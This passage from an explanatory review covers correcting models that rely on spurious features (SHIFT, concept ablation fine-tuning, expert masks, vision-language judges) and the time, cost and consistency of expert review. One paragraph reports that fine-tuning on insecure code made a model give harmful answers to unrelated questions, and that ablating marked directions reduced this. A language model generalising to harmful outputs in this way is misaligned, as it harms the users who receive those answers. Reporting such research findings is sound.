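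Changes to the network's internal activity also tended to shift the answer and the report together (correlation 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty). This suggests that the model partly used the same computation for both, which makes its reports more credible than explanations learned by imitation. An expert could ask such a model whether its diagnosis would change without the patient's race, but would still have to think of asking about race, just as users of concept-based explanations had to think of the hospital tag. The expert could also remove race from the record and rerun the model, which is more reliable.

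### Judging internal features

Experts can judge what the network computes internally instead of the reasoning it writes. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*. It describes the model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can often guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

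In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used such features for a correction method called SHIFT. Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses women. Gender and profession therefore fitted the labels equally well, like the hospital tag and the cloudy lungs in the worked example. The method has four steps:

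1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
2. Find the internal features with the largest effect on its answers.
3. Have a person inspect these features and mark those that are irrelevant to the task, such as features for female names or pronouns.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

On biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, the correction raised accuracy from about 62% to about 88%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the marked features still switched off, raised it to about 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The classifier's answers matched the person's gender about 87% of the time before the correction and about 54% afterwards, close to chance. These figures measure behaviour, so the correction changed the classifier itself. Nobody had to relabel a biography or know in advance that gender was the problem.

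Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to the training of whole language models in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. In their method, a person or another language model looks at the texts associated with directions in the model's internal activity and marks the directions that should play no part in the task. During further training, the software removes each marked direction v, a vector of length 1, from the internal activity h:

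h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For instance, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), h′ is (3, 0). The model cannot reduce its training error by using the missing direction, so it has to learn the task another way. The researchers stop removing the direction after training, whereas SHIFT keeps the unwanted features switched off.

In their most striking test, they trained a model on computer code with security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Removing the marked directions during training cut the harmful answers roughly tenfold, and the model still learned the coding task just as well. The method also worked on two sets of multiple-choice questions with planted spurious features. It doesn't change the training data, so it would be useful when no unbiased data exist, as with the pneumonia patients.

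In both studies, the researchers or a language model made the judgements, not domain experts. Recognizing that gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a professor takes no special training. Medical features would be harder to judge because a feature that responds to pregnancy, for example, could be a wrong reason for one diagnosis but essential to another. A physician would have to judge it separately for each task.

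The physician would also have to infer from examples what a feature represents, and highlighted example images misled the participants in Sixt and colleagues' experiment. Text may be easier to interpret than highlighted pictures, but a feature's apparent meaning can still be too narrow or too broad. An unmarked feature can carry the same information as a marked one, like the dark border that replaced the hospital tag as the model's cue. The balanced biographies would have exposed such a substitute in the SHIFT experiment, and a hospital would need comparable cases to detect one.

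## How much time experts need and how consistent they are

The expert time a correction takes depends mainly on what the experts review. One judgement about a curve or a rule changes the predictions for every patient it covers, while a mask or a highlighted sentence corrects a single training case.

### Measured effort

Two of the case studies timed the review of a whole model. In the Münster study by Hegselmann and colleagues, three people inspected 85 curves together in 4 hours, or 12 person-hours. In the survey by Digitale and colleagues, 25 clinicians each rated 46 rules in a median of 19.9 minutes, or about 8 person-hours in total. Each reviewer spent about 26 seconds on a rule, compared with about 3 minutes on a curve. But because 25 clinicians rated every rule, each rule took almost 11 minutes of their combined time, slightly more than the 8.5 minutes for each curve.

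The Münster figure doesn't include the time a senior physician spent before training, helping to sort and merge 1,362 recorded variables. But it does include the time of the model's developer, who was one of the three inspectors, so the two physicians spent only 8 hours on the inspection itself.

Reviewing rules takes much less time than reviewing cases. The data on ventilated children contained 56,378 four-hour periods, and spending 20 seconds on each would take 313 hours.

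Marking the evidence in a single text can take much longer than 20 seconds. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of texts with marked evidence, four medical professionals marked 125 medical articles at an average of 31 minutes per article. Lay workers took 5 minutes for a film review and 21 minutes for passages of 800 to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), which was longer than the researchers had expected.

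In *ER-Test* (2022), crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a text, 110 seconds to mark only the reasons for a label, and 263 seconds to do both. Asking for reasons as well as a label therefore takes nearly as long as labelling a second text, and is worthwhile only if the reasons help the model more than a second label would. Feedback on individual words took much less time relative to labelling in the early experiment by Raghavan and colleagues, where judging a word took a fifth as long as labelling a document.

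Steps of difficult reasoning take experts the most time to check. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians marked every step in language models' solutions to difficult problems, and other reviewers checked the marks in three further rounds. The work took more than 500 hours. According to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the set has 1,860 marked steps, so each took about 16 minutes. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts spent 945 hours checking questions and the reasoning behind their answers. They kept 449 questions and spent an average of 2.1 hours per question kept, including time on those they rejected.

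Published figures on how long experts take to make image masks or write rubrics are hard to find, so the table includes a hypothetical time for masks and none for rubrics.

| Unit of review | Reviewers | Time per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 3 people together | 3 minutes | 12 person-hours for 85 |
| Rule | 25 clinicians separately | 26 seconds each | 8 person-hours for 46 |
| Evidence in a medical article | 1 medical professional | 31 minutes | 65 hours for 125 |
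| Step of mathematical reasoning | Experts, with three rounds of checks | 16 minutes for all rounds | Over 500 hours for 1,860 |
| Image mask (hypothetical) | 1 expert | 20 seconds | 56 hours for 10,000 |
| Rubric | – | No measured time | – |

A radiologist might need less than 20 seconds to drag a box over a hospital tag but could take several minutes to trace the margin of a breast mass.

Figures on pay are just as incomplete. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, paid ten reviewers with clinical or biomedical expertise about $2 for each medical training question they checked. That would be $30 an hour at four minutes per question, or $60 an hour at two minutes. The medical professionals who worked on *ERASER* cost about $13 per article, or $25 an hour, in 2019.

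How people are paid may also affect how long they take. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, gave nearly the same text task to crowd workers for a flat fee and to students for course credit. The crowd workers finished in 19 minutes on average and the students in 24. The researchers suspect that the crowd workers hurried because finishing sooner raised their hourly pay.

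### Ways to save effort

The simplest way to save experts time is to let software discard material before they see it. Wang, Gu and colleagues in Guangzhou used the lasso to reduce 3,198 rules to 389. At 26 seconds a rule, this would save each reviewer about 20 hours. But software selects for predictive value and may discard something an expert needs to see. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that their automatic selection of curves might have removed important confounders, which the physicians could then no longer detect.

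Experts who review single cases can get a false impression of a model if the model selects the cases they see. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset of 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. After about ten examples, the model had learned only a few of the red clusters and confidently classified everything else as blue. Active learning then kept selecting points at the edges of the known clusters, where the model was uncertain. The model soon did well on those points, so a person who saw only them would have thought that it worked everywhere. Popordanoska and colleagues call this *narrative bias*.

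As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues show the person a summary of the whole model. The software sorts the data into ten clusters and displays a typical point and the predicted label for each. The person picks a cluster where the model seems to be wrong and supplies a counterexample. In the experiment, a program played the person's role and could look up which points the model had misclassified. A physician would have to notice the fault from the summary, which may describe the model badly. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that summaries take more thought than single cases, and suggest showing one only when further corrections no longer change the model.

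Another option is to pick the cases in which the model is most confident, as Satriani and colleagues did. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) tried this on knee X-rays, some of which had a hospital tag. The tag appeared in 56% of the images picked for high confidence, 25% of those picked at random and 2% of those on which the model was least certain. An expert who reviewed the uncertain cases, as in ordinary active learning, would rarely have seen a tag.

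Experts can also mark fewer images and mark them less precisely. Rao and colleagues used boxes because they take less work to draw than exact outlines. With boxes on 25 photographs (1% of one training set), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the classification score fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the photographs worked about as well as boxes on all of them. In the hypothetical example, drawing 1% of the 10,000 masks would take 33 minutes, and drawing 10% would take 5.6 hours.

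These results measure where the heatmap points. The savings may be smaller for a rare fault. If a tag appears on 2% of X-rays, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of containing no tag, so a penalty on the region outside the box would have no tag to act on. Picking cases by confidence would help if the model is more confident when the tag is present.

Experts save the most time when software can apply one of their judgements to every image, as with the plant biologist's rule about the background of the sugar beet photographs.

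### A vision-language model in the expert's place

Koebler and colleagues extend this idea to images in which the irrelevant part is harder to identify. The expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class, such as an arthritic knee. A large vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then applies these descriptions to individual images.

The software picks the training images on which the small classifier is most confident. It computes a heatmap for each image and groups the highlighted pixels into a few clusters by position. The vision-language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) receives the image, the clusters and the expert's description, and writes an argument about whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second call to the same model turns each argument into a yes or no. The software then makes a mask from the clusters judged irrelevant and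 trains the classifier further with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

In the knee data, half of the images of healthy knees had a hospital tag but only 2.5% of the images of arthritic knees did, so the classifier learned to treat the tag as a sign of health. It did worst on arthritic knees with a tag. Masks for 256 images raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 16 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. Rebalancing the training data helped that group more but lowered overall accuracy, and it requires someone to record which images have a tag. Masks also improved the worst group's accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages were the spurious feature.

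At 20 seconds per mask, an expert could have marked the 256 knee images in about 85 minutes and the 1,024 skin images in just under 6 hours. Much of the time saved therefore comes from picking the right images, and replacing the expert matters more for larger sets.

#### New errors

The substitute can misjudge what it sees. Koebler and colleagues measured how often a cluster that the model called spurious really contained part of the tag:

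| Vision-language model | Correct verdicts | Gain in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better judges produced larger gains, which suggests that the content of the masks matters. But most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were wrong and its masks still raised accuracy by 9 points, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. Training on masks with random verdicts would show how much, as it did in visual question answering. The measure also ignores tags that the model failed to flag, so the model could miss some and still get a perfect score.

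A vision-language model may repeat the same mistake on hundreds of images, whereas a tired radiologist's mistakes are scattered. An error in the expert's description would be repeated in the same way. GPT-4o could not identify which parts of a knee matter for arthritis, so it flagged only the tags. In the skin photographs, it flagged everything except the lesion, so the classifier would have learned to ignore any diagnostic information in the surrounding skin unless the dermatologist had mentioned it.

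The clusters can also be wrong. When Koebler and colleagues replaced their own method with a general segmentation program, the program often put the tag and parts of the knee into one segment. The verdicts were just as accurate, but the gain fell from 16 points to 11. The approach also requires the spurious feature to occupy its own part of the image, so it would not work for a feature such as the size of a follicle.

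Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging checked the results. They agreed with 88% of the choices of irrelevant clusters and 87% of the arguments. Physicians might be stricter, especially about arguments that sound medically plausible.

### The quality of quick corrections

Quick corrections are useful only if people make them well. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested this with 713 lay participants in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs of people, overlaid with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The researchers scored each answer by the share of the true face area that the final box covered.

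In the first experiment, participants scored 0.76 on average, which Pesenti and colleagues consider fairly high. However, 24 of the 40 boxes were already correct and eight more covered a quarter of the face. Someone who confirmed every box would therefore have scored

(24 × 1 + 8 × 0.25 + 8 × 0) / 40 = 0.65.

Participants improved on this for the easy photographs, scoring 0.88. For the difficult ones they scored 0.62, slightly worse than if they had changed nothing. They fixed many wrong boxes but also moved correct ones off the face. A hospital that collects quick corrections should therefore let experts skip cases they are unsure about, or the corrections may damage explanations that were right.

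#### Order effects

The experiment was mainly designed to test whether the order of the cases affects the corrections. Pesenti and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues (2021), in which people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it. If the same happened during training, the quality of an expert's feedback would depend on which cases the expert saw first.

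Pesenti and colleagues object that Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. In their first experiment, 359 people saw the same 40 photographs, but the model's wrong boxes came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group. All three groups scored 0.75 or 0.76. The one clear effect was on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. On these, the final boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped less with the model's (0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other groups), which suggests that they relied on it slightly less. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second, and hardly any on the quality of their corrections.

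This is good evidence that order matters little when people can check an explanation by looking. Experts often can't be as certain whether a curve or a highlighted region is medically reasonable, which makes those judgments more like the ones about the difficult photographs, where the small effect appeared. Experts may also behave differently from lay people. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which experts were more likely than novices to examine a system's outputs before deciding whether to rely on them.

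#### Trust after giving feedback

In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Pesenti and colleagues point out that this study relied on questionnaires, which often predict behaviour poorly.

The 2026 study gives weaker support for the effect than its abstract suggests. In the first of its three experiments, 107 crowd workers checked 90 images for faces. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also corrected its boxes. The abstract reports that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment found only that people who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. Two of the four groups were carried over from the 2020 study, so this was only partly a new test.

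The other two experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that mattered most. Some participants corrected the list, but this did not affect their trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a face box feels like fixing an obvious mistake, while choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

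In all three experiments, the system's accuracy stayed at 80%, but participants thought the face detector got worse and the text classifier got better. A clinician's impression that a model has improved after corrections is therefore poor evidence that it has.

### What each task demands

Drawing masks takes the least technical skill, since a radiologist only has to recognise a region and know that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Writing a class description for a vision-language model takes no drawing, but experts may find it hard to put into words what they have learned to see. Koebler and colleagues list this difficulty as a limitation of their method.

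The medical experts who inspected seven rules for *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* had no difficulty interpreting them and could judge each one separately. The survey on ventilated children was harder because clinicians had to estimate the outcome for a whole group of patients from a few medians and ranges. Curves are harder still because a reviewer has to understand a graph of risk scores and know how the hospital measured and treated its patients.

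Projects that ask people to check written reasoning usually test them first. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of scientific and logical problems, required annotators to have a bachelor's degree, and those who checked the scientific problems also had to pass a competency test. *OMIBench* (2026), which contains olympiad problems, required annotators to agree with an expert on at least 80% of 30 trial items. Most of the annotators for *Hard2Verify* had advanced degrees in mathematics, and they also had the official solutions, whereas a physician who checks a model's diagnosis often has no such reference.

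Writing a rubric requires experts to predict which faults future answers might have and decide how much each should count. The experts at Vanguard had an easier task because they only had to grade existing answers and explain their grades.

### Agreement between experts

Researchers tend to measure agreement less when experts cost more. For *ERASER*, two or three lay workers marked each text, but only one medical professional marked each article, which the researchers considered appropriate given the professionals' expertise. Researchers did not measure agreement in the Münster inspection either.

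Digitale and colleagues had 25 separate sets of ratings, which differed by profession and years of experience, but these differences had little effect on the result. When the researchers used only the senior physicians' ratings, 8 of the 11 most disputed rules stayed the same and the models performed about as well. Some overlap was inevitable because 12 of the 25 raters were senior physicians.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

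κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 for whether a medical training question was acceptable. In their final check, 94.8% of the questions passed. If two reviewers each pass that share at random, they already agree on 90.1% of the questions, so a kappa of 0.85 would mean that they agree on about 98.5%. This is high agreement, but most of the questions had no fault to disagree about.

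Agreement was lower when physicians corrected medical reasoning for *MedPRMBench*. The second physician changed 17.1% of the records, even though seeing the first physician's work probably made agreement more likely. For *LSR-Ben*, three people independently looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they still gave three different answers after further checks, the researchers dropped the solution. Dropping these solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the cases on which experts really disagree.

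Repeated checks can still miss errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* found five faulty solutions among those that *Hard2Verify* had marked as entirely correct after three rounds of review, more than a tenth of that group. One of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist.

Adding more experts helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n ratings then has an error variance of

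σ² · (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n.

If experts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five experts' ratings reduces the variance to 20% of one expert's, and averaging 25 reduces it to 4%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls to 44% and 33%, and no number of experts can bring it below 30%. Five clinicians could rate the 46 rules in less than 2 person-hours instead of 8. If their errors are that correlated, the hours saved might be better spent investigating the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagree.
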